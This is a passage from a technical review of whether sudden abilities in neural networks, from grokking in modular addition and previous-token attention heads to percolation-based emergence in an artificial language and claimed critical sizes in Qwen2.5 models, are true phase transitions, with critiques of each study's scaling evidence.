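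A fixed number of steps can also create a boundary where the fully trained network has none. If the delay grows exponentially as f falls but stays finite, the network eventually generalizes at every fraction. The boundary is then the fraction at which the delay reaches 40,000 steps, and training for ten times as many steps would lower it by about six percentage points. Similarly, the temperature at which a liquid seems to solidify into glass depends on how fast it cools. A limited budget can also favor less data. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on another task in which networks generalized from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one in the time allowed.

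Extending the runs would test this. At p = 397, about 284,000 steps would give the networks as many passes as at p = 149. Bi and colleagues report that 50 seeds at one setting took two to four hours on one GPU for the smaller primes, so repeating all 11 fractions should take roughly 300 hours. If the boundary stayed near 0.42, the step limit would not explain its position. Longer runs might also reveal a second peak in the single-peaked distributions, since networks stopped halfway through the change would fill the valley between two peaks.

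The team drew one training set for each combination of p and f and used it for all 50 seeds. The scatter between seeds therefore comes only from the starting weights and the training process. An unusually easy training set would shift all 50 results together, and adding seeds would not average that out. Each prime had its own training set, so the agreement between crossings limits how large such shifts can be. However, the error of 0.11 on the Binder minimum does not include them.

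The width of the network also stayed at 128, so the network had more dimensions than numbers to represent for nine of the 13 primes in the first sweep, but fewer for all six in the second. The negative Binder minimum appeared only at the two largest primes, where the width is smallest relative to p. It could be an early sign of a first-order transition at infinite p, or it could result from the network having too few dimensions. Repeating the largest primes at width 256 would help to distinguish these explanations.

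### Training time as the control parameter

Other physicists have looked for the transition over the course of training. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, used networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters. At each moment in training, Wang placed the parameters on a random graph. The parameters with the largest 10% of gradients each pass part of their gradient to their neighbours, which may set off an avalanche of further transfers. The size s of the largest avalanche follows s ∝ N^D, where N is the number of parameters. D was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards.

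The task was XOR, and the networks trained on all four possible inputs. This left no new examples to generalize to, so it wasn't grokking in the usual sense. The first paper states that a companion study found an identical pattern in modular addition. But that study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), reports that D moved in the opposite direction, falling from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang interprets this as two systems approaching the same critical point, D = 1, from different sides.

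The method almost guarantees a value of D near 1. Every avalanche starts with a tenth of the parameters and lasts at most 20 rounds, so its size must lie between 0.1N and 20N. Across a 25-fold range of model sizes, raising D from 1 to 1.2 changes the largest avalanche by less than a factor of two. Fitting D also uses all the model sizes at once, so it produces a single curve over time and can't show whether the change is sharper in larger models.

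Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the analogy with magnets further in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 30 two-layer networks with 500 neurons on half the table for p = 97, with a different training set for each seed. Their control parameter is the epoch (one pass through the training set), which they treat as an inverse temperature. The order parameter is the sum of all squared weights, and weight decay corresponds to the magnetic field. They acknowledge that the networks aren't in equilibrium and that their optimizer doesn't apply weight decay quite as the analogy requires.

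In this experiment, the variance of the order parameter peaked at epoch 118, but average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. Chen and colleagues placed the transition at 145 because grokking is about generalization. These two markers can differ in a finite system, but the gap should close as the system grows, and they don't show that it does. Their fit of the susceptibility between epochs 153 and 171 gives an exponent of γ = 0.48 if the transition is at 145, but the same decline implies a γ of about 1.4 if it is at 118. For the order parameter, they fitted epochs 180 to 256, although every network had reached 99% accuracy by epoch 182.

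They also calculated the exponents by renormalization, a method that merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how the couplings change. Neurons have no natural neighbours, so the researchers first ordered them so that strongly coupled neurons were close together. This order is weak, since the closest pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant ones. They then merged the neurons in pairs and fitted a 2 × 2 matrix that relates the average first- and second-neighbour couplings before merging to those after. Each eigenvalue Λ of this matrix gives an exponent, y = log₂|Λ|.

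The eigenvalues were 1.571 and −1.616. The negative one means that a small deviation from the critical point changes sign every time the neurons are merged. Chen and colleagues attribute this to having kept only two couplings and not to anything physical, and they remove the sign by merging twice. But the same feature makes the two eigenvalues almost equal in size. The sum of the diagonal entries is close to zero, so both eigenvalues are roughly ±√2.54, where −2.54 is the determinant. That one number is enough to reproduce all five exponents fairly well:

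| Exponent | Fitted directly | From both eigenvalues | From the determinant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.51 |
| β | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.49 |
| γ | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.51 |
| ν | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.49 |
| δ | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.05 |

The agreement within 10% is therefore much closer to one successful prediction than to five. The matrix is also estimated from little data. The fit uses 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but the central one and its four nearest neighbours carry 97% of the total weight. Each row of the matrix therefore has three unknowns, including a constant, that are determined mostly by five points.

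The paper's best evidence doesn't depend on the matrix. Chen and colleagues trained 350 more networks at seven values of p and recorded when each reached 50% test accuracy. The spread of these times, divided by their average, shrank as p^(−0.71), and the average accuracy curves narrowed at a similar rate. Unlike the induction-head studies, this experiment compares the width of a change in training across several system sizes, and the width shrinks as it should at a transition. But a larger table also averages over more sums, which could make runs with different seeds more alike without any transition. If the timing depended on an average over independent parts, the spread would shrink as p^(−0.5) with p parts and as p^(−1) with p² parts, and the measured exponent lies between these two values.

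This narrowing could sharpen the boundary in f. If timing in the transformers follows the same law, its relative spread falls about fourfold between p = 53 and p = 397. With a limit of 40,000 steps, the fraction at which networks just fail to generalize in time would then vary less between seeds as p grows, so the rise of m would steepen even if every network would have generalized eventually.

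## The copying head in a solvable model of attention

In modular addition, 50 networks per setting were too few to show whether the transition has a jump. For a simple enough mechanism, theorists can calculate whether it does. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phase Transitions in Attention* for the previous-token head, the half of an induction head that copies each token into the position after it. They found that the head forms through a first-order transition in a network with standard attention, while copying develops through a crossover with a simplified kind of attention.

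### The task and the network

Each input is a sequence of L tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens. At each position, the network has to output the previous token. At the first position, it has to output the last token of the sequence. For the sequence 3 1 4 2, the correct output is 2 3 1 4. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences. In the main experiments, L = 25 and V = 5.

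The network has a single attention head. It turns each token and its position into a vector, computes a score for every pair of positions, and converts the scores into attention weights. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the vectors by an output matrix. Standard attention converts scores with the softmax function, so each position's weights are positive and add up to 1. Linear attention, which is easier to analyse, divides the scores by L, so its weights can be negative or all zero.

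### A landscape over attention patterns

Many different settings of the network's weights produce the same attention pattern, so Lavie and colleagues calculate how probable each pattern is, given the training data. They start from weights drawn at random from bell curves and average over all the settings that produce a given pattern G. The negative logarithm of the resulting probability is

S(G) = ½ yᵀ(g GᵀCG + σ²I)⁻¹y + ½ GᵀK⁻¹G + logarithmic terms.

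Here y lists the right answers, C measures how similar the tokens and positions in the training sequences are, g is the variance of the output weights, and σ² is the amount of noise assumed in the answers. The y term is high if no likely output matrix could turn this pattern's sums into the right answers. K describes how attention patterns vary across networks with random weights, so the K term is high for patterns that random weights rarely produce. S is lowest at the most probable pattern. More training data gives the y term more influence, which can move the minimum.

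The symmetry of the task leaves two patterns that matter:

G = c₁U + c_G G*.

U is uniform attention over all positions and G* is perfect copying, both scaled to the same overall size. Their strengths, c₁ and c_G, are the order parameters. For L = 25 and V = 5, the K term penalizes copying about 35 times as heavily as uniform attention of the same strength. But uniform attention carries almost no information about the previous token.

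In terms of c₁ and c_G, S is χL times a function whose shape stays the same as χ grows. The theory shrinks both the noise and the variance of the weights by a factor of χ. As χL grows, the probability concentrates at the function's lowest point, so χL acts as the system size.

### Softmax attention: two competing minima

Softmax weights add up to 1, so more copying means less uniform attention, and one order parameter is enough. Let w be the share of attention that a position gives to its predecessor. With the variances of the weights set to 1, and leaving out small corrections, the landscape is

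S = (χL/2) × [ln²R − A w²/(q + B)],

- R = (L − 1)w/(1 − w), the attention on the predecessor relative to any other position
- q = w² + (1 − w)²/(L − 1), the sum of the squared attention weights
- A = P(V − 1)/(VLs) and B = Vs/P, where s = σ²/L is 1.2 in the experiments.

The penalty for an attention pattern, ln²R, is zero for uniform attention and rises as the head puts more weight on the predecessor. The benefit depends on w²/q, the proportion of the variation in the correct answers that an output matrix could recover. It is 1/L for uniform attention and 1 for perfect copying. It rises slowly at first, because the other 24 tokens together outweigh the predecessor, then steeply, and then levels off. The steep rise can create a second minimum.

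Evaluating the formula for L = 25 gives a single minimum, near uniform attention, up to about P = 275. A second minimum then appears, and it is the only one left after about P = 305. At about P = 285 it becomes the deeper of the two, and w jumps from 6% to 19% while the recoverable proportion jumps from 8% to 55%. This is a first-order transition, which Lavie and colleagues place near P = 300. For long sequences, they find the threshold grows as L ln²L.

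### Linear attention: a transition, then a crossover

With linear attention, the lowest point of the landscape up to P ≈ 23 is where both order parameters are zero and the network outputs nothing. Beyond that, the minimum moves away from zero without jumping, so the transition is continuous. As it moves, c₁ grows while c_G stays small. Reversing the signs of both the attention and the output matrix doesn't change the output, so there are two equivalent minima, like the "up" and "down" states of a magnet.

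Lavie and colleagues' formula suggests that at this transition the network mostly learns to output something rather than nothing, which is a simpler explanation than theirs, that the network starts to use the frequencies of the tokens in the sequence. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of (L + 1)(L + V − 1), and this product equals L(L + V) + (V − 1), or 750 + 4 here. The 750 comes from the benefit of giving every token a probability of 1/5, and only the 4 comes from using frequencies. The squared error per token is 1 if the network outputs nothing, 0.8 if it always answers 1/5, and 0.768 if it makes the best use of the frequencies. A softmax network has no such transition because its attention can't be switched off.

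At P ≈ 322, the landscape around zero begins to slope down in the copying direction too. This would be a second transition if the two strengths were independent, but they are slightly coupled. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy landscape:

S = ½r₁φ₁² + ½r₂φ₂² − Jφ₁φ₂ + fourth-order terms.

For small φ₂, the minimum is at φ₂ ≈ Jφ₁/r₂, so φ₂ becomes nonzero as soon as φ₁ does. It grows quickly as r₂ approaches zero but has no threshold of its own. In the same way, a weak external field turns a magnet's continuous transition into a crossover. In the attention network, copying strengthens and uniform attention declines beyond P ≈ 400.

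The trained networks show these stages. The last column comes from the softmax formula above:

| Training sequences P | Linear attention | Softmax attention | Share on the predecessor (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost none | Uniform | 4% |
| 100 | Uniform | Uniform | 4% |
| 300 | Copying begins to show | Copying begins to show | 20% |
| 800 | Clear copying | Clear copying | 36% |

With linear attention, the loss falls quickly but continuously at small P, plateaus, and then declines slowly. With softmax attention, the loss stays high until P ≈ 300 and then drops abruptly. Even at P = 800, the formula gives the predecessor only about a third of the attention, but that is 13 times as much as any other position gets.

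### How well trained networks agree

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 values of P, using vectors of 10,000 numbers and χ = 30. They trained first with Adam, a standard optimizer, and then with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every update. If run long enough, this second method samples attention patterns with the probabilities the theory assigns them.

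The softmax networks matched the theory almost perfectly with both methods. The linear networks also matched it closely under Adam, but under the noisy method they deviated from it between P = 300 and 600, where copying takes over. Even there, the two patterns captured more than 80% of the attention. The agreement on the first linear transition is harder to judge because the theory predicts it at P = 23, the description of the experiments places it at about 100, and the only value tested between 20 and 100 was 60.

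The linear networks trained with Adam fell into two clusters, one with a higher loss than the other. Lavie and colleagues excluded the higher-loss runs because those had reached a local minimum instead of the lowest one. This seems fair for a test of where the lowest minimum is, since they selected runs by loss and not by agreement with the theory. All the softmax runs reached the lowest minimum. Two clusters therefore appeared with linear attention, which learns copying through a crossover, but not with softmax attention, which has a first-order transition. This is another reason not to treat clusters of runs, like those in the addition experiments, as phases.

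The success of the softmax runs is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula gives two minima only between about P = 275 and 305, and at most two of the 14 values tested (275 and 300) lie in that range. At the other values, the landscape has only one minimum to find.

An optimizer may also switch at a different value of P than the theory predicts. Training starts near uniform attention, so without noise a network could stay in that minimum until it disappears at about P = 305, instead of leaving at 285, when the other minimum becomes deeper. Values of P spaced 25 apart can't distinguish these two predictions, but longer sequences could. At L = 100, with the same s, the formula predicts that the other minimum becomes deeper at about P = 1,800, while the uniform one doesn't disappear until about 3,400.

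The noisy runs don't resolve this, because each started where Adam had stopped. According to the formula, at the threshold with χ = 30, the patterns between the two minima are roughly a billion times less probable than the minima, so a run that starts in one minimum would hardly ever reach the other.

### Whether the transition sharpens

The experiments don't test this. Lavie and colleagues trained networks with other sequence lengths and vocabularies, and the drop in loss moved as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the predicted position of the threshold, but they didn't measure how the width of the drop changes, and they kept the network's width and χ fixed.

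The main experiment couldn't have measured the width, because at χ = 30 and L = 25 the formula predicts that the odds between the two minima go from 9:1 to 1:9 within about one training sequence. A direct test would use smaller values of χ. The same change should take about ten sequences at χ = 3 and about three at χ = 10. A team could sample many networks at closely spaced values of P and check whether the width is proportional to 1/χ.

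Even a successful test would leave open what counts as the system's size, because increasing χ reduces noise without adding parts to the system. A single spin also switches abruptly between down and up as the temperature approaches zero, but physicists don't call that a phase transition. The sequence length L is a more natural system size, but changing it also changes the shape of the landscape. At L = 10, with V = 5 and the same variances, the softmax formula has only one minimum at every P. The share of attention on the predecessor therefore rises smoothly, from 12% at P = 53 to 30% at P = 98, and reducing the noise would not turn this rise into a jump. Softmax attention produces a first-order transition only if the sequences are long enough.

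An earlier theory has a clearer system size. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed an attention layer that can attend by position or by meaning. They let the number of dimensions per token, d, and the number of training examples, n, grow together while keeping n/d fixed, just as Nadler and Fink did with patterns and weights in the perceptron. As n/d increases, the setting with the lowest loss switches from attending by position to attending by meaning.

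### Why learning times don't distinguish the two

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives another theory that predicts how long induction heads take to form. In its model, a two-layer network sees N items with their labels and has to give the label of one of them. The theory predicts when each of three parameters first exceeds ½. The output parameter takes time proportional to N. Both attention parameters take time proportional to N², and the one for the previous-token head comes last. Simulations agree with these predictions.

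Lavie and colleagues argue that such results, however precise, can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, because a smooth curve also passes ½ at some moment. Suppose two quantities both reach ½ at time N², but the first takes 0.1N² to rise and the second takes N. At N = 10, both rises last 10 units of time. At N = 1,000, both midpoints are at time one million, but the first rise lasts 100,000 units and the second lasts 1,000. Only the second rise gets shorter relative to the time of its midpoint as N grows.

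(Lavie and colleagues describe the two-layer network as a simplified linear transformer, but its attention uses softmax. The difference matters here because their own result is that the kind of attention determines the kind of transition.)

### From the copying task to language models

The calculation assumes that the network's width is much greater than the sequence length, L. In the experiments, the width was 400 times L. To match that ratio, a language model with a context of 2,048 tokens would need vectors of more than 800,000 numbers. The theory also assumes that σ² is much larger than the squared error summed over a sequence. In the experiments, σ² was 30, and that sum should be about 25 × 0.8 = 20 before copying appears. The close match for softmax suggests that this second assumption has little effect on the theory's accuracy, at least at L = 25.

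Training the head on the copying task itself is a bigger simplification, because language-model training doesn't reward a head for outputting the previous token. In the two-layer theory, the previous-token head gets little training signal until the rest of the circuit is in place, and then forms quickly. A one-layer model leaves out this dependence between parts, which Singh and colleagues linked to the sudden drop in loss. Lavie and colleagues say that a two-layer network is the natural next step and that the kind of transition could change.

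The theory also compares networks trained to completion on different amounts of data. The jumps that Olsson and colleagues reported happened during training, and one kind of change can occur without the other. In their 2023 study of Bayesian transitions, Chen and colleagues trained a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions, where its solutions form polygons. Bayesian sampling showed a switch from pentagons to hexagons at 600 to 700 training examples, close to the predicted 600, but they never saw ordinary training make that switch. They suggest that two solutions may be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for an optimizer to get from one to the other.

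The effect of context length provides a rough check on whether the copying theory describes pretraining. The theory's threshold grows as L ln²L, so doubling the sequence length L more than doubles the number of sequences needed. But according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context cuts by about 35% the number of passages a language model processes before induction heads emerge. Natural text, unlike random tokens, repeats itself, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the explanation, the theory's threshold can't serve as a forecast for language models.

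Lavie and colleagues conclude more broadly that a first-order transition gives no warning and makes the onset of an ability intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. Their own results weaken this claim, because their formula predicted where the loss would drop across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. A team could measure the threshold at a few short lengths and extrapolate to longer ones. The lack of warning applies across separate networks, each trained on more data than the last. But within one training run the weights change in small steps, so the attention on the previous token has to pass through the values between 6% and 19%, and closely spaced checkpoints would record this.

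## Learning a formal language: emergence as percolation

Lavie and colleagues calculated a threshold from the properties of an attention head. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues derived one from the training data instead (*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, 2025). They treat each fact a network has seen as a link in a random graph, and propose that the network can infer unseen facts once enough links form a large cluster. Physicists call the formation of such a cluster percolation.

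### An artificial language

The language in the experiments resembles simple English. Its grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, as in "Tall man slowly walked to short building", but its words are numbered tokens such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496", so a network can learn only from the sentences which words go together.

The base version has 900 entities (subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, split into ten classes of 90 entities and 1,800 properties each. Under the descriptive constraints, a sentence may describe an entity only with a property from its own class, so a man can be stoic but a telephone can't. Separate "relative" constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with each of 200 verbs.

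During training, each entity appears with only 270 of its class's 1,800 properties, or 15%. The other 1,530 are also valid, but the network never sees them with that entity. It can learn that they are valid only by working out which entities and properties belong to the same class.

Lubana and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on three tasks. In free generation, which made up 80% of the training data, the network writes a valid sentence of its own. In unscrambling, it puts shuffled words back in order, and in conditional generation it writes a sentence that contains given words. Each training step (iteration) used 128 fresh examples, so the number of iterations also measures how much data the network has seen.

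### A stricter definition of emergence

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Lubana and colleagues' stricter definition requires that, as data, compute or model size grows, performance on a task improves discontinuously, several tasks improve at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the network learning some general regularity in the data. A single steep benchmark curve isn't enough to show emergence under this definition, because researchers also have to identify what the network learned and measure it separately.

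Requiring a discontinuity is a weak point of the definition. In an earlier version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues (2024) required only "nonlinear" improvement. Nearly every learning curve is nonlinear, and no finite network has a true discontinuity, so neither criterion distinguishes phase transitions from other changes. The definition also requires only that the regularity and the ability appear together, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

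### Grammar first, then the classes

The networks began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 iterations. At around 1,000 iterations, grammatical accuracy reached its maximum and the share of sentences that obeyed the relative constraints rose suddenly from near zero to near 100%. Unscrambling and conditional generation improved shortly afterwards, mainly on sentences that don't require knowing which properties an entity can have.

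The model took much longer to learn the descriptive constraints. The share of valid descriptions stayed slightly above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, until about 10,000 iterations. It then rose to 30–35%, and performance on the other two tasks improved again after a slight delay.

Lubana and colleagues interpret this rise as a switch from memorizing pairs to inferring classes. They estimate that a network that only memorized pairs could have reached about 15% by iteration 10,000. Even after memorizing every training pair, it would be right on the 15% of valid pairs it had memorized and, by chance, on a tenth of the rest, for a total of 23.5%. But this limit applies to pairs chosen at random. In free generation the network produces the property itself, so a memorizer that used only training pairs would always be right.

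A comparison in the 2024 version is better evidence of inference. The networks assigned only very slightly higher probability to sentences with training pairs than to sentences with pairs drawn from all valid pairs, most of which never occur in training. However, the comparison covers every word in the sentence, including many that don't depend on the pairing.

### Guarding against a metric artifact

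To check that the scoring rule didn't create the jumps, the team tracked continuous measures, such as the loss on each task and the probability of a valid property, alongside the pass-or-fail ones. The losses dropped at the same points where the other scores improved, although the drop at 10,000 iterations was small. Per-token accuracy in unscrambling, which gives partial credit, also improved suddenly, but its later improvement was visible only when the researchers enlarged the plot.

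These checks make a scoring artifact unlikely for the changes at 1,000 iterations. The later change is less certain because the plots use a logarithmic time axis. As with Pythia, this can make steady progress look like a sudden start. For example, a score that rose at a constant rate from 10% at the start to 30% at iteration 50,000 would be at 10.4% after 1,000 iterations and 14% after 10,000.

### Percolation on a two-sided graph

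The model of the later change starts with a graph that has entities on one side and properties on the other. Each training sentence that describes an entity with a property links the two. Suppose the network has seen that a man can walk, a man can jump and a lawyer can walk. The path from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "jump" suggests that a lawyer can jump too. If no path connects two words, the data gives no such evidence that they can go together.

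Let |E| be the number of entities and |K| the number of properties, and suppose each possible link is present with probability p. Starting from one entity, we reach about p|K| properties, and each of those leads to about p|E| further entities. One entity therefore leads to p²|E||K| others. If this number is below 1, the chain soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain can go on and a giant cluster forms. The threshold is

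p_c = 1/√(|E||K|).

An equivalent condition, which *Two-mode geometry controls multiscale organization in bipartite systems* (2026) derives for the same kind of graph, is that the average number of links per entity multiplied by the average number per property equals 1. Multiplying p_c by the number of possible pairs gives the number of links at the threshold, √(|E||K|). For the smallest and largest languages in the experiments, with 900 entities each, the values are:

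| | 14,800 properties | 38,800 properties |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 13.3 million | 34.9 million |
| Links at the threshold | 3,650 | 5,909 |
| Links per entity | 4.06 | 6.57 |
| Links per property | 0.247 | 0.152 |

Dividing the language into ten classes doesn't change the total number of links needed. Each class has a tenth of the entities and a tenth of the properties, so it needs a tenth of the links.

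Just above the threshold, the giant cluster's share of the nodes grows in proportion to p − p_c, as in the simple random graph. A pair can be inferred only if both of its members are in the cluster, so the share of pairs that can be inferred grows as (p − p_c)². In a large graph with 20 properties per entity and 10% more links than the threshold, the cluster contains 28% of the entities and 7% of the properties, so it connects only 2% of pairs. With twice as many links as the threshold, it connects 33%. The ability should therefore appear gradually even if the theory is exactly right.

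*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a similar graph for language models. The nodes are skills, and a language model can combine two skills if a path connects them. The paper doesn't identify which links a particular network has, whereas in the artificial language the researchers know every pair the network has seen.

### How the point of emergence moves

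Each iteration adds about the same number of pairs, so the theory predicts that the number of iterations before emergence is proportional to √(|E||K|). Increasing the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 should delay emergence by a factor of 1.62. If emergence instead required training on a fixed share of all pairs, the factor would be 2.62.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network on languages with different numbers of properties. They divided the iteration number by a power of |K| and looked for the power at which the curves' turning points lined up. The 2024 version gives results for 16 languages and for two numbers of entities:

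| Measurement | Power with 900 entities | Power with 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Valid descriptions in free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank of a valid property in unscrambling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy in unscrambling | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss on the correct unscrambled sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The result for free generation matches the prediction. Adding descriptive properties didn't change when the networks learned grammar and the relative constraints, which is also expected, because neither depends on those properties.

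Unscrambling accuracy doesn't fit the prediction. Its exponent is 1.5, so the delay grows by a factor of 4.2 across the range rather than the predicted 1.62. Fitting two straight lines to each accuracy curve and using the point where they meet gave a similar exponent of 1.4. The researchers suggest that the network needs extra time to learn the circuit for unscrambling, but they don't explain the exponent.

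The match in free generation is also looser than the single number 0.5 suggests. For the probability of a valid property, the whole curves aligned best at a power between 0.5 and 1, and only the turning points aligned best at 0.5. The researchers judged the alignment by eye. For some measures they also divided the score by a power of |K|, because accuracy need not be proportional to cluster size. This is reasonable, but it adds another adjustable parameter to a comparison that covers less than a threefold range of sizes.

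### Closer to finite-size scaling, but without a test of width

This experiment is still more informative than a single steep curve, because it keeps the network fixed, enlarges the task, and compares the results with an exponent derived from a theory. Dividing by √|K| gives a control parameter whose threshold stays in one place. This resembles the step in the perceptron study where Nadler and Fink replaced the number of patterns with the number per weight. The next step in finite-size scaling is to check whether the curves then get steeper as the system grows.

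Lubana and colleagues report that the curves keep a very similar shape, but they don't measure the curves' widths. If rescaling time made the curves coincide completely, that would suggest a crossover, as it did for longer answers in the GPT-3 formula.

However, even percolation theory predicts little narrowing in this experiment, because the number of entities stays fixed. When properties greatly outnumber entities, the graph behaves much like a random graph of entities in which two entities are linked if they share a property. The width of the transition then depends mainly on the number of entities, which stays at 90 per class as properties are added. A better test would multiply the numbers of entities and properties by eight, which should halve the relative width.

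The evidence also includes no measurement of fluctuations. The team averaged three seeds per setting, which is too few to estimate a susceptibility or a Binder cumulant. Averaging can also smooth out real jumps if they come at different times. The team plotted some of the individual runs, and their turning points were close together, but Baherwani and colleagues found that when their networks acquired an ability depended on the starting weights.

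### Whether the network follows the cluster

The theory doesn't account well for when learning starts. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, which gives roughly 32 pairs per iteration. At that rate, the data for the base language crosses the threshold of 4,025 links after about 126 iterations. By iteration 1,000, the large clusters contain nearly all the entities and about 80% of the properties. Yet the networks didn't start to learn the descriptive constraints until about iteration 10,000, roughly 80 times the number of iterations needed to cross the threshold.

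Perhaps a network has to see a pair several times before it learns the link. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times in their estimate for a memorizing network. If we count only pairs that have appeared at least four times, and assume that all training pairs are equally common, the threshold moves to about iteration 7,300, close to the observed change. But larger languages repeat each pair less often, so this version of the theory predicts a power of about 0.85 across the range of sizes they tested. Counting every pair gives the correct power, 0.5, but the wrong time for the change.

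The theory also assumes that the network can follow paths of any length. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the match with percolation is exact only for an unlimited number of inference steps. Near the threshold many paths are long, and the experiments don't show that a two-layer transformer can follow them.

The researchers didn't measure the cluster inside the network, and the 2024 version explains that it is hard to define which entities and properties a network has joined together. They did record attention patterns. When the network was generating a property, its attention to the subject stayed low between about 5,000 and 30,000 iterations and rose substantially only later. The network needs information about the subject to generate a property that suits it, so slow learning of attention may explain much of the delay.

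The square-root law is also consistent with explanations other than percolation. Lubana and colleagues note that the amount of data any method needs to tell the classes apart follows the same law. A network could therefore show the predicted shift by grouping words with similar statistics, without following paths through a graph. *From Approximation to Emergence* restates the model as a rule that an ability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities percolates, which goes well beyond this evidence.

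A more direct test would use the record of which pairs the network has trained on. At any iteration, a path of training pairs connects the words in some valid unseen pairs but not in others. If inference depends on the words being in the same cluster, the network should assign the connected pairs a higher probability, even when the words are equally common.

### Later tests of connected evidence

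Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, carried out a test of this kind on a different task. Their networks had to learn the function

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ and f₂ are random tables. If two pairs (x₁, x₂) give the same intermediate result, one can replace the other without changing the answer. The training data supports a replacement if both pairs appear with the same x₃ and give the same answer. The researchers linked inputs that differ by a supported replacement, and called an input "covered" if a path connects it to a training example.

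Accuracy on inputs without such a path stayed at the level of guessing, so connection matters. But one piece of evidence per replacement wasn't enough. With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples already covered every input in the main test set, yet the networks needed about 20,000 to reach nearly perfect accuracy. Within a given training set, they learned inputs faster when several shared contexts supported the replacements.

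Chang and colleagues proved that if each replacement needs k shared contexts, the amount of data needed grows with the number of tokens n roughly as

N ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2. The measured exponent was 2.26, and exponents were stable for networks from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. As in the calculation for repeated entity–property pairs, requiring more evidence raises the exponent, so a measured exponent can indicate how much evidence a network needs.

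They also found that pairs with the same intermediate result had more similar internal representations when the data gave more evidence that they were interchangeable. Interventions showed that the networks used these representations. In another version of the task, x₂ also affected the answer directly, so two pairs were interchangeable only if they had the same x₂. The networks then formed separate groups for each value of x₂, as the graph predicts. This is much stronger evidence than the location of a threshold alone that internal structure follows connections in the data.

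Chang and colleagues call the rise near 20,000 examples a sharp phase transition, based on a curve for only one number of tokens. Their scaling law tests the threshold's location but not its width. They could test the width by plotting accuracy against N/n^2.26 for several values of n and checking whether the curves get steeper as n increases.

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea without training a network. They arranged unrelated words on a grid and gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B a random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk got longer, the model's internal representations of the words came to resemble the grid. The researchers measured this by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. This total reached its minimum shortly before the model rapidly improved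 at naming a valid next word.

The walk length at which accuracy began to rise faster followed a power law in grid size. Park and colleagues suggest percolation as an explanation but call the analogy loose, because their graphs are small. They say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of 100. The sizes in the formal-language experiments differ by less than a factor of three.

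Even a direct measurement of internal structure may not reveal when an ability appears. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) finds that grouping inputs by their intermediate result is necessary but not sufficient for generalization, since the network must also learn to use that result. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) revisits the task with words on a grid and finds that models often form the right representations but can't use them flexibly. A large cluster could therefore form inside a network well before its performance improves, and one change could be sharper than the other.

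## Claims of a critical model size and the test they would need to pass

Other researchers have reported transitions in language models without the size comparison that Park and colleagues called for. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, give a critical size of about 7 billion parameters. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, find a sudden change about 42% of the way through the layers of five existing models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, find one during the training of a network with 3.6 million parameters. *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 conference paper, treats 12 abilities as phase transitions because their scores follow S-shaped (sigmoid) curves.

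| | What varied | What grew | Networks | Crossover as a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Haghighat | Randomness of the output, then model size | Nothing besides model size | Six sizes, one model of each | Not tested |
| Alpay and Kilictas | Position in the stack of layers | Parameter count, from 1.5 to 30 billion | Five models of different origin | Not tested |
| Hong and Hong | Training time | Nothing | One size, five seeds | Not tested |
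| *Phase-Transitional Scaling* | Not named in the abstract | No system size named | 48 comparisons, no seed count given | Power laws only |

### A critical size in the gap between two models

Sun and Haghighat used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model continued passages from Wikipedia for 1,024 tokens at a range of sampling temperatures. The researchers treated the vector t that represents each token as a spin, and defined the energy of a text of L tokens as

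E = (1/L) × Σ t_i · t_j, summed over all pairs i and j.

This sum can't be negative, but the reported energies are, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign. If so, a low energy means that the vectors point in similar directions. In all six models, the energy rose to about −4 at a temperature of 1.2, where the text turned into nonsense. At higher temperatures, the energy of the three smaller models fell again, while that of the three larger ones stayed high. Sun and Haghighat conclude that only the larger models recognize their own output as nonsense, and that this ability emerges at about 7 billion parameters.

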